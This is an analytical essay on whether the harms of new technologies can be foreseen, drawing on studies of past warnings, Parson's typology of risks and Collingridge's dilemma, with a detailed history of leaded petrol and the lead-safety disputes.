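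Retrospective technology assessment tests the claim more carefully by comparing what people predicted when a technology was new with what happened. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), using predictions made from 1876, when the telephone was invented, to 1940. Some were very good. In 1878, when others expected the telephone to carry concerts and sermons to audiences, Alexander Graham Bell told British investors that wires would link homes, shops and factories through a central office, and later link cities. Pool found that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with a sense of what customers would pay for.

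Wider social effects were harder to predict because they worked against each other. The telephone helped firms crowd their offices into city-centre skyscrapers, since they no longer needed to send messengers to the factory, but it also helped people and businesses move out to the suburbs. Someone who correctly predicted one of these effects could still have been wrong about what would happen to cities overall.

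Pool's results show that people can foresee some social consequences, but they give less reason to think people can foresee harms. Bell's forecast was also a business plan, and he and his successors spent decades making it come true. People who warn of a danger rarely have that advantage, and if others heed the warning in time, the forecast may never come true.

### How many warnings came true

Mazur's book comes closest to measuring how far people should have trusted warnings. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book, including alarms over DDT, thalidomide, mercury pollution and X-rays, and compared each warning with later scientific findings. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. That is 58 per cent valid, but with so few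 cases, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent if they were a random sample of such warnings.

Mazur found that valid warnings usually looked different from false alarms at the outset. They came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agency or a citizens' group. The scientists' warnings proved true more than twice as often as the others. Warnings that appeared in isolation also proved true more often than those that came while other health scares were in the news. The amount of press coverage made no difference, even when somebody had worked hard to increase it.

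This counts against the strongest form of scepticism, since a newspaper reader in the 1960s could have checked where a warning came from. But the clues are not reliable. Carson was a writer outside any research institution, and her book came out soon after two other scares, so her warning looked weak by Mazur's criteria. The MMR paper looked strong because it came from medical researchers and appeared in a leading journal. Mazur also found his clues by looking back at 31 cases whose outcomes he knew, and he could easily have found a pattern by chance. The clues need to be tested on new warnings before the outcomes are known.

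Hansen and Tickner's result looks very different. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm or an example of over-regulation. They found 88 and confirmed only four as "regulatory false positives". A case qualified only if a regulator had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The chapter's list of cases divides as follows.

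| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk creates another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three confirmed cases are the swine flu vaccination, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize for fear of a crop disease. Only saccharin and irradiation involve a warning about a technology.

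Many of the risks that critics of regulation called false alarms were real, which is a serious embarrassment for those critics. Several appeared in a late book by Wildavsky, which counted acid rain and global warming as false alarms. Anyone who says that true warnings were impossible to recognise should also admit that sceptics have often been too quick to call warnings false.

But the figure of four depends heavily on the definition. The MMR alarm was false by any ordinary standard, and it frightened parents and reduced vaccination in Britain, but it is not counted because no regulator acted on it. Cases where precaution created a new danger, which were Wildavsky's main worry, are counted separately. Cases where the evidence falls short of high confidence in safety are classed as undecided, which is the largest category. It includes the cranberry scare, which Mazur counts as a false alarm.

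Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the 2007 article also called many risks real without proof of actual or potential harm. In his view, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts and statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Of the cases they consider settled, 28 were real risks and four were false alarms. That proportion of false alarms, one in eight, is much higher than four in 88 but still low.

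The two counts are compatible because they start from different collections. Mazur counted how many prominent warnings were true, while Hansen and Tickner counted how many accusations of overreaction were fair. A low figure in their study means that critics of regulation often wrongly call it an overreaction. It is little help in estimating how often warnings are wrong, because they didn't start from a list of warnings. To support their conclusion that false positives are rare compared with missed hazards, they would need to count both from the same starting list. Mazur's figure is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to believe a new warning, though it applies only to warnings that had already become famous.

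Hansen and Tickner's account of the four confirmed cases supports the sceptics. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and regulators in 1977 could not have known that the mechanism was irrelevant to people. Hansen and Tickner conclude that more research would not have prevented any of the four mistakes. If regulators can't always recognise a false warning at the time, they presumably can't always recognise a true one either.

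### What a warning is worth

An invented example shows how warnings can precede most disasters and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose that 10 per cent of new technologies are seriously harmful, and that somebody raises a warning about 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 30 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, we get:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody warns | 80 | 270 | 350 |
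| Nobody warns | 20 | 630 | 650 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A historian who studies the 100 harmful technologies will find that people had warned about 80 of them, and may conclude that society ignores good advice. A regulator who receives the 350 warnings will find that only 80, or about 23 per cent, are true. Both counts are correct. The warnings do carry information, since a technology that attracts one is about seven times as likely to be harmful as one that does not. But a regulator who assumes a given warning is false will usually be right.

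The regulator may still have good reason to act. Suppose a measure would prevent the harm completely and costs the same whether or not the harm is real. With a 23 per cent chance of harm, the measure is worth taking, on average, if the harm would be more than about 4.4 times the cost. If only 1 per cent of technologies were harmful, a warning would mean a 2.6 per cent chance of harm, and the harm would have to be more than about 38 times the cost. More accurate warnings would justify acting against smaller harms. If people raised the alarm over only 10 per cent of harmless technologies, with 10 per cent of all technologies harmful as before, a warning would mean a 47 per cent chance of harm, and the harm would have to be more than about 2.1 times the cost.

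A less restrictive measure can be worthwhile when a ban is not. Suppose a technology has a 23 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, and a permanent ban would cause losses of 40 units. The ban would prevent 23 units of harm on average, which is less than the losses it causes. A limit on exposure that prevents half the harm and causes losses of only 5 units would be worthwhile, because it would prevent 11.5 units of harm on average.

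A reversible measure can do even better. Suppose the first year of the ban costs 4 of the total 40 units, and a study during that year will settle whether the harm is real. The regulator can suspend the technology for a year and make the ban permanent only if the study finds harm. The average cost is then 4 units plus 23 per cent of the remaining 36, or about 12, while the average harm prevented is 23 units. The suspension is worthwhile if the potential harm is above about 54 units, compared with 175 for an immediate permanent ban.

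The savings depend on regulators reversing the measure when the evidence changes. Hansen and Tickner suggest that officials can catch over-regulation quickly, but in one of their own cases, the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. Mazur adds that a false warning damages regulators' credibility, which makes the next danger harder to handle. This damage remains even after they lift the measure.

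There must also be time to learn something before the harm occurs. In 1976 a member of the committee advising on swine flu proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This would have spared the people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome. Other members rejected the idea because distributing and giving the vaccine would take too long. They had some reason to worry, because in the 1957 epidemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began.

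## The view that it depends on how the harm arises

A new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, builds on this point in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Engineers make new products partly from old materials and processes, which behave as they always have. For example, a factory that adopts a new process using benzene will still expose its workers to a bone marrow poison, and people can predict this before the process spreads. If Parson is right, there is no general answer to whether people can foresee harms early.

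Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and considered whether people knew enough about each risk to choose a response, and whether they had the technical, legal and political means to carry it out. He describes six kinds of risk. Industrial democracies have managed the first three in this table fairly well and the last three badly.

| Kind of risk | Example | Early knowledge | Control |
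|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mechanism of harm | Pollution from burning fuel | Good, since people can measure the flows and know what they do | Slow at first, but it catches up |
| System with built-in precaution | Nuclear power stations | Poor on how a failure would unfold | Strong, with few operators and many safeguards |
| Scientific research itself | Early genetic engineering | Very poor, with experts divided on whether a risk exists | Strong, since funders can stop the work |
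| Newly identified mechanism | Photochemical smog | None until somebody discovers it, then disputed | Weak, since the product is in wide use |
| Harm that depends on social responses | Smartphones | Poor until people have changed their habits | Weak, since regulators have to govern behaviour |
| Loosely defined technology | Nanotechnology | Poor, since one name covers many different risks | Weak, since rules miss their target |

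### Risks that societies have managed fairly well

Parson thinks that when a technology causes harm through familiar mechanisms, regulation is not easy, but ignorance is not what prevents it. Campaigners for control often fail in their first attempt or two. As the number of cars or factories grows, they find it easier to show that the pollution matters, while engineers show that cleaner designs are affordable. Collingridge stressed that growth makes a technology harder to change, and Parson adds that it also strengthens the case for changing it. He calls the outcome a success only where the environment can recover after controls arrive late.

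Nuclear power is a harder test, because Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology. Serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so engineers can neither calculate the risk well nor learn much about it from experience. But they can install a backup valve without knowing which valve will fail. Everybody could see that a major release of radiation would be dreadful, a few competent organisations ran the plants, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. This matters for the information horn of the dilemma, because people may know enough to justify a safeguard long before they can predict an accident.

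Parson compares nuclear power with coal to show that the safeguards worked. He attributes about 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, while pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. He argues that if the United States replaced its coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors and had three such disasters a year, it would still save thousands of lives. On his own figures, the switch would have saved only about 1,100 lives in 2010, although it would have saved about 11,500 in 2004, when coal pollution was worse. He also counts roughly fifty deaths from the Fukushima evacuation, far fewer than Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi did, but nuclear power compares well with coal even with their higher figure. Parson accepts that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare catastrophes, and that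 nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons do not have comparable safeguards.

Parson's examples of dangerous research are the first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, in the early 1970s; work to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals; and particle colliders that a few physicists feared could destroy the Earth. Nobody could calculate these risks with any authority. But public agencies paid for much of the research, and the scientists involved formed a community small enough to debate the risks together. Biologists held off on the DNA experiments while experts assessed them, then went ahead under tighter laboratory rules. Physicists could assess the colliders without delaying them, because they took so long to build. American officials had suspended funding for the influenza work and were still assessing it when Parson wrote, in about 2016.

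He admits that the assessments may have been little more than a formality, and that the work may have turned out safe by luck. The safe outcomes cannot rule this out, because even if the DNA experiments and the colliders had each carried a one in ten chance of catastrophe, there would still have been an 81 per cent chance that neither caused one.

### Risks that societies have managed badly

According to Parson, nearly all the most difficult environmental disputes of the past half century began when somebody discovered a new way for a familiar activity to do harm. In the 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that car exhaust was producing the smog over Los Angeles. Later researchers traced acid rain to distant chimneys and the thinning of the ozone layer to CFCs. Such harms are hard both to establish and to control when they are first discovered, because scientists have honest doubts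 about any new mechanism, manufacturers have a reason to magnify those doubts, and regulators may need new legal powers before they can act. Parson therefore expects a new mechanism of harm to predict trouble better than a new technology does.

Some harms depend on what people do with a product. A mild case is that drivers who buy more efficient cars travel further because each mile costs less, and so lose up to a third of the fuel saving. Parson's stronger cases include the effects of smartphones and social media on driving safety and on teenagers' social and sexual behaviour, and the possibility that parents will compete to give their children genetic advantages. Early knowledge is poor because the harm depends on choices that nobody has yet made. Control is difficult because the same device can be useful or harmful. Regulators therefore have to govern its use, which is harder to police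 and may interfere with people's liberty, as in the long American argument over whether to restrict guns or the behaviour of their owners.

Other technologies are hard to regulate because they lack a precise definition. Parson's examples include genetically modified organisms, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, each of which covers many activities with different risks. People who debate such a broad category may never discuss any particular mechanism of harm. Legislators who base rules on it can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Researchers easily found ways around clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell research.

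### Parson's remedies

Parson expects the difficult kinds of risk to become more common as human activity puts more pressure on natural systems and general-purpose technologies spread. To improve knowledge, he proposes a kind of risk assessment that takes speculation seriously. Assessors would ask how people might want to use a new capability, trace the ways it could do harm, and state their uncertainty openly, in numbers if possible. They would not have to prove that any of these harms will happen.

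On control, Parson would let regulators act earlier and on weaker evidence, if necessary by restricting research or banning particular uses in advance. His example is gene-editing kits, which were starting to go on sale for about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists own such kits, he argues, a government that did nothing earlier can only hope that no harm results. Because early rules will often be wrong, regulators should be able to tighten, loosen or redraw them as they learn. They would need technical expertise and broader powers to do this, and Parson concedes that some authority would move from elected bodies to experts.

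This is a reasonable response to late knowledge, but it does not solve the problem of false alarms. As Wildavsky warned, an assessor who asks how people might misuse a capability will think of many harms that never occur. Parson hopes this speculation will be disciplined but says little about where the discipline would come from. Regulators would also have to be as willing to loosen rules as to tighten them, and the slow return of food irradiation in the United States suggests that they may not be.

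### Telling the kind of harm in advance

Parson's classification would be most useful if a regulator could apply it to a new product. For some of the six kinds, a regulator can. They can check a list of ingredients for known poisons, and can easily see whether a risk comes from research. Parson also gives two signs that a harm will depend on social responses. The first is that the technology offers a general capability with many uses. The second is that some of those uses involve a familiar temptation, such as an immediate pleasure with bad effects later or a private gain that leaves other people worse off. Someone could have checked the smartphone for both signs at its launch.

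But no one can place a product under "newly identified mechanism" until someone has identified the mechanism. In 1970 a conscientious official would have checked CFCs for the dangers then familiar, such as poisoning and fire, and found little to worry about. The category that best supports Collingridge is therefore the one that regulators cannot use at the time. Parson also drew up his categories after seeing how the cases turned out, so they may fit past cases better than future ones. The same may be true of Mazur's clues to true warnings.

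Leaded petrol is a difficult case for the idea that societies manage familiar harms well. Lead was a familiar poison, and the European Environment Agency records that Yandell Henderson told the 1925 conference that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" and that lead poisoning would come on insidiously. Motorists still burned leaded petrol for decades. Parson could reply that he claims only that ignorance was not the obstacle, which fits the case well. He could also reply that the real harm came from small doses, and that he counts harm from a known poison at levels once thought safe as a new mechanism. The second reply is less convincing, because if a defender can reclassify every badly managed hazard as new, no case can count against the theory.

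Climate change raises a similar difficulty. Parson does not think it fits the pattern of newly identified mechanisms, because scientists have understood its basic mechanism for more than a century. It therefore seems to be a familiar harm, but it has not been managed well.

A single technology can belong to several categories. Nuclear reactors have safeguards that nuclear waste lacks. Rachel Carson attacked pesticides and other chemicals for building up in animals' bodies, and in the 1990s Theo Colborn and her colleagues found that much smaller amounts of some of them could disturb hormones. Parson lists climate engineering both as a technology whose harms depend on social responses and as a loosely defined one, and he says that his six types overlap and are not a taxonomy. The overlaps matter little if a regulator classifies each harm separately, since a product may carry one harm that people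 can foresee and another that they cannot.

Knowing the mechanism can also make a warning more believable. In the previous section's invented example, where one technology in ten was harmful, a warning was right 23 per cent of the time. Suppose that half of the products containing an established poison are harmful. A warning of the same quality about one of these products would be right 73 per cent of the time. An official could therefore reasonably dismiss a warning about an unheard-of mechanism but not one about lead.

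### Collingridge's answer

People who accept the dilemma have proposed solutions to both halves of it. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two options, keeping regulation flexible enough to follow what people learn and predicting as early as possible the futures a technology might bring. Collingridge had little faith in prediction and wanted both the technology and the rules to be flexible. His remedy was corrigibility, which, in the definition Croy quotes, requires that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and that a mistake "imposes only small costs which can be eliminated quickly and at little expense".

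Collingridge thought this amounted to the same thing as choosing systems that are easy to control, or keeping future options open. He also wanted continuous monitoring, which he described as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". Genus and Stirling explain the main ideas he used to compare technologies:

- *Control cost* is the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. When nobody can estimate it beforehand, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they have to be abandoned.
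- *Flexibility* means having a range of options. An electricity system made of many small generators can change direction more easily than one that depends on a few huge stations, but it gives up some economies of scale.
- *Insensitivity to error* means that a wrong choice turns out almost as well as the right one would have, because people find and correct the mistake quickly and it costs little in the meantime.

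Suppose a town may need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity supply, or only 400. It can build one large station for £1,000 million, or up to ten 100-megawatt stations for £120 million each, stopping when it has enough. If the town needs the full amount, the small stations cost £200 million more. If it needs only 400 megawatts, it builds four small stations and saves £520 million. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of low demand is above about 28 per cent.

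The calculation also shows a weakness in Collingridge's answer. He insisted that people should judge flexibility from the system itself, and the town can see without forecasting anything that small stations are more flexible. But to decide whether that flexibility is worth the extra money, it needs at least a rough idea of the chance of low demand. This is Croy's objection again. His example is that nobody in 1908 could have said what it would cost to monitor cars for air pollution. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) makes the related point that anyone who wants to prevent a later loss of control must first deal with the early lack of knowledge.

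Croy proposes that when people know very little, they should develop several alternatives and make sure that some of them are corrigible, without requiring every technology to be corrigible. This seems more practical than Collingridge's stricter version. Liebert and Schmidt remark in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether.

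Long latency is as much of a problem for Collingridge as for Wildavsky's trial and error. A product that causes cancer after thirty years is not corrigible in Collingridge's sense, even if its makers could easily replace it, and a buyer who doesn't suspect the cancer will not know that the product isn't corrigible. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (2024), a white paper on computing, points out that some harms also cannot be undone once people find them.

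### The hedging circle

Forecasts can also create the conditions that seem to confirm them. Collingridge called one version of this the "hedging circle", and Genus and Stirling retell his example of energy demand. Planners most fear failing to supply enough electricity, so they assume demand will grow quickly and build large power stations. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, so demand does grow, and the planners feel justified in making another high forecast. Smaller generators and energy efficiency look like a gamble by comparison, although they might have met people's needs at lower cost.

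Planners cannot detect such a mistake by monitoring alone, because demand has risen just as they predicted. They could find out only by comparing their region with one that had spent the money on insulation and efficient appliances instead. This is a reason to keep alternatives in use even when the main technology seems to be working well. Without alternatives, people may never discover a mistake, and they lose a means of correcting it.

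### Who takes part in decisions

People who profit from a technology may disagree with those it harms about whether it has gone wrong. Collingridge distrusted leaving this decision to experts, who he thought were often too optimistic and too narrowly technical, and tended to serve the governments and large organisations that commissioned their work. One obstacle he described is what Genus and Stirling call the "Kehoe" problem, after a scientist whose dominance of research on environmental lead in the 1930s led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge wanted experts to argue openly for different sides, and people who usually have no say to join in.

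Genus and Stirling sympathise with this aim but find that he does not explain how to decide in advance who counts as affected by a technology, how to bring those people into the decision, or how to give them real influence when others have far more power. They add that later writers on responsible innovation have not solved these problems either.

This is a serious gap, because people outside the official process may hold the information needed to find a mistake. British slaughterhouse workers, for example, knew that plants were breaking the BSE rules. But participation can also slow action down. In his later work Collingridge wanted different interest groups to share power, with each holding a veto. Vetoes that might let workers stop an unsafe factory from opening might also let an owner stop one from being closed. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between Collingridge's preference for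 small steps and problems such as climate change that call for large and urgent ones.

### Questions that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement between the three views comes down to four questions that historians can put to any particular case.

1. Did somebody give a specific warning before lock-in? The view that those in power ignored warnings needs the answer to be yes for most harmful technologies. Parson's argument leads one to expect it for familiar mechanisms and much less often for new ones.
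2. Could an impartial expert have told the warning from a false alarm at the time? Sceptics doubt it. The doubt is weakest when scientists had already established how the harm would come about, and strongest when the warning depended on a mechanism that nobody had yet tested.
3. Who held the information? If only a company's own chemists knew of the danger, hindsight may excuse the regulators but not the company. If nobody knew, it matters whether anyone had a good reason to look.
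4. Did a cheap response exist? If people could have switched to a good substitute, or tried the product on a small scale first, a weak warning was enough to justify doing so. If not, it was more reasonable to wait for better evidence.

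## Leaded petrol: a known poison sold over objections

Leaded petrol contains a little tetraethyl lead, an additive that makes car engines run better. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and several scientists objected to the additive before many motorists were using it. Companies sold it anyway for more than fifty years.

### Engine knock and its cures

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark ignites it. Higher compression gets more work from each gallon. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, told the conference that cars used only about 5 per cent of the energy in petrol, but engineers could not simply raise the compression because a high-compression engine began to "knock" under a heavy load. The fuel burned 60 or 70 times faster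 than normal, with a noise that alarmed drivers and a force that could damage the engine.

Kettering's laboratory found several cures, including iodine, benzene and alcohol. In December 1921 a team under the engineer Thomas Midgley discovered that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol also worked. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, reports that the lead additive cost about a penny a gallon, and that petrol needed 10 to 20 per cent ethanol for the same effect.

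Midgley knew the alternatives well. In October 1921 he drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on a blend with 30 per cent alcohol, and he told fellow engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". Cost was one disadvantage. Midgley thought alcohol from crop waste would cost two dollars a gallon, although the Ford company later quoted a price of 10 to 20 cents for alcohol. In 1923 he calculated that leaded petrol could earn about $36 million a year. By April 1925 he was telling chemists that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available", which his own earlier work contradicted. Ethanol was a real option, and two dozen other industrial countries already used it in motor fuel. Benzene, another substitute, would not have been an improvement because it destroys bone marrow.

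### A launch without data

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that leaded petrol would be a "serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang in the air near the ground in busy streets. That December, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming asked the chairman of General Motors whether the company had considered this. Midgley replied on 30 December that the company had thought hard about it, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale a month later.

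Clark's letter gave a specific warning before the first sale, but he had inferred the danger from chemistry, and neither side had measured anything. The Public Health Service had no money for a study, so another government agency, the Bureau of Mines, did one with money from General Motors. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up in 1924 to sell the additive, had the right to approve the drafts. The bureau exposed animals to diluted exhaust and reported little danger. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

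The day before the bureau's report came out, a fifth worker died at Standard Oil's new plant in Bayway, New Jersey, and more than thirty others were seriously ill. Men making tetraethyl lead there had begun to hallucinate and had to be put in straitjackets. Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist, put the deaths at all the plants at between 11 and 15, while Kovarik gives figures that add up to at least 19. These men had breathed or touched the concentrated liquid, so their deaths proved little about exhaust. But the deaths made the additive notorious, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. In February Henderson (1925) wrote that an investigating commission was imperative. The manufacturers suspended sales on 5 May, and Cumming held a conference in Washington on 20 May.

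### The conference of May 1925

Cumming began by admitting that no federal law gave him power over a product like leaded petrol. Henderson replied that Cumming would have had that power if petrol were a food.

Henderson, who had earlier refused to study the additive for General Motors, then estimated how much lead people would inhale. He knew how much carbon monoxide they breathed in heavy traffic, and from that he calculated a daily dose of about half a milligram of lead in the busiest streets and 2.5 milligrams in a garage. He cited an authority who thought one milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning.

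Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country every year. He wanted proof of safety before sales resumed. His colleague David Edsall was sure that there was a hazard, but said, "How severe I am not prepared to say". He thought only a large and prolonged study could settle that. Hamilton doubted that anyone could enforce precautions in every garage in the country, and asked the chemists to find a substitute. She said British chemists had replaced a poisonous varnish for warplanes in 1917, during the war, after 12 deaths.

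Robert Kehoe, an industry toxicologist, answered that opinions were no reason to throw away a valuable fuel. He promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard, the company would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment". This left the burden of proof with the critics. The European Environment Agency also credits Henderson with a forecast that year that proved correct: leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger.

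### The study of 252 men

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report by January 1926 if possible, using only public money. Its members included Edsall and Reid Hunt, a Harvard pharmacologist who had privately warned General Motors about the additive. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the study the committee commissioned. Doctors examined men in Ohio, where leaded petrol had been on sale longest, and compared them with men from two factories full of lead dust.

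| Men examined | Number | Evidence of lead in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | Small amounts |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | Practically the same |
| Garage and petrol workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | Slightly more |
| Garage and petrol workers, leaded petrol | 57 | More again, with 15 per cent of men above a high mark |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | Far more, with over 80 per cent above the same mark |

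The threshold for a high lead level was 0.3 milligrams per gram of ash from the men's faeces. The doctors also counted red blood cells with dark specks, another sign of lead, and measured forearm strength, which lead poisoning reduces. Only one doctor knew which fuel each man used. He gave the men random numbers and removed buttons that might identify their employer. Clark, who had sent the warning in 1922, was among the chemists who measured the lead.

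None of the men exposed to leaded petrol had recognisable lead poisoning after about two years. The committee concluded there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided the states regulated its sale and use.

The work was careful but could not settle the matter. Even with no cases among 134 exposed men, the true rate could have been about 2 per cent. A labour representative at the conference had counted roughly 767,000 drivers, garage hands and petrol sellers in the country, 2 per cent of whom would be more than 15,000 people. All the subjects were adult men, and nearly all were well enough to work. Leaded petrol had never made up more than 5 per cent of sales in Dayton or Cincinnati, where most of the drivers and garage workers studied were based. Both groups of drivers breathed much the same street air, so comparing them could not show what would happen once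 every car burned leaded petrol.

The committee recognised much of this. It wrote that it had studied few people for a short time, and that wider use might create a greater hazard. It warned that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually result in poisoning or in "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". (Kovarik and the European Environment Agency both quote this as "of obvious character", which reverses the meaning.) It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the service to ask Congress for money to continue it.

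The European Environment Agency reports that the Public Health Service never did the research, and that the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for all studies of the additive over the next forty years. The committee's final report also left out a recommendation from one member, Charles-Edward Winslow of Yale, to keep looking for safer additives. The service drafted rules for the states, but their regular medical checks covered people who made or mixed the additive, not the public. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol and called it "entirely safe" for the public, a more definite claim than the experts of 1926 had made.

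### Kehoe's threshold

For most of those forty years the leading authority on lead was Kehoe. He ran the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which started with $130,000 from the Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and General Motors, and he was also Ethyl's medical director. In *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards*, a paper on leaded petrol, Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak acknowledge that the laboratory sent the company reports on its studies.

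Kehoe's position grew out of an argument he had partly won. At the 1925 conference he said he had found lead in the excreta of men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol. Aub and Edsall were convinced that healthy people excreted little or no lead, and they blamed his methods. But that autumn the government's chemists tested ten of their laboratory's staff, who had no known exposure, and found lead in every sample. He later found lead in Mexican farmers who lived far from any industry.

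He concluded that lead in the body was natural and that people excreted about as much as they took in. He argued that lead did no harm below a certain level, and that the public was far below it. To find that level, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years, and looked for effects that a doctor could detect. Doctors came to treat 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as the danger point for adults, and 60 for children.

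This reasoning had two gaps. Everyone might have had lead in their bodies because everyone was contaminated, in which case Kehoe's "unexposed" subjects were no use for comparison. Harm could also begin at levels too low for a doctor to notice illness. Edsall had said in 1925 that for every worker with obvious lead poisoning, many more had vague complaints that doctors were likely to overlook. Any independent laboratory could have investigated either point, but hardly any were working on the subject. Because the lead companies were paying for almost all the research, they seldom needed to manufacture doubt about other people's findings, as the tobacco companies had to.

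### How Patterson and Needleman overturned it

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem by accident while measuring lead in meteorites and minerals to calculate the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, clothing and his hair kept contaminating his samples. He developed strict methods to keep it out, and realised that earlier scientists had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead.

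In 1965 Patterson published the argument in a medical journal. He proposed calling lead levels in modern people "typical" and reserving "natural" for pre-industrial levels. The European Environment Agency reports that he and his colleagues estimated that modern people had about 600 times as much lead in their bodies as pre-industrial people. Later measurements in polar ice and ocean sediments confirmed that industry had greatly increased the lead in the environment. Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and recommended printing it so that others could see its faults and demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

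Patterson had disproved the claim that these amounts were natural, but he had not measured any damage. Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, measured it in a 1979 paper. A blood test mainly reflects recent exposure, so he used milk teeth, which store lead for years. His team collected teeth from more than 2,000 children and compared the lead in them with the children's intelligence and behaviour, allowing for differences such as family background. Children with more lead did worse, scoring about five IQ points lower on average.

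If a whole population loses five IQ points, a loss that industry representatives called small, the share of people below 70 doubles, from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent, and the share above 130 falls by more than half. These figures use the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

A study like this can't completely rule out other differences between the children's homes, and critics raised this objection for years. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and a law firm representing Ethyl prompted another investigation in 1991. Needleman co-wrote the agency's chapter on leaded petrol, so its account of these disputes is partly his own. Kovarik, who had no part in the disputes, also reports that both investigations cleared Needleman and that researchers in other countries replicated his results.

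### Could anyone have found this sooner?

By 1925 doctors knew that lead builds up in the body and that small daily doses can poison people. They also knew that swallowing lead paint made children ill, which an Australian doctor had observed in 1892. They did not know that lead could lower the intelligence of a child who seemed healthy. The critics at the conference were thinking mostly of garage workers, drivers and people in crowded streets.

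The amount of lead in the air was the easiest thing to check. Hunt estimated for the committee that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre, based on a test by the Ethyl Corporation's laboratory, which found that most of the lead stayed in the engine. Henderson's figure of half a milligram a day implies more than 100 micrograms per cubic metre in heavy traffic. Philadelphia's air contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms per cubic metre in 1977, about 70 times Hunt's estimate and about a seventieth of Henderson's, although Henderson was describing only the worst streets. The committee's doctors already had instruments for sampling air in garages. If the service had put these instruments on a few street corners every year from 1926, it would have seen that Hunt was wrong.

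The effect on children was harder to find, though finding it did not require an enormous study. Researchers need about 140 children in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference in IQ. The committee had examined 252 men in a few months, and psychologists in the 1920s were already giving intelligence tests to schoolchildren. Measuring the lead in children's bodies would have been more difficult. Aub had needed several months to learn how to analyse bone, and a single milk tooth may have held too little lead for the methods of the day. Researchers would also have had to separate the effects of lead from those of poverty, since children in run-down houses swallowed more lead paint.

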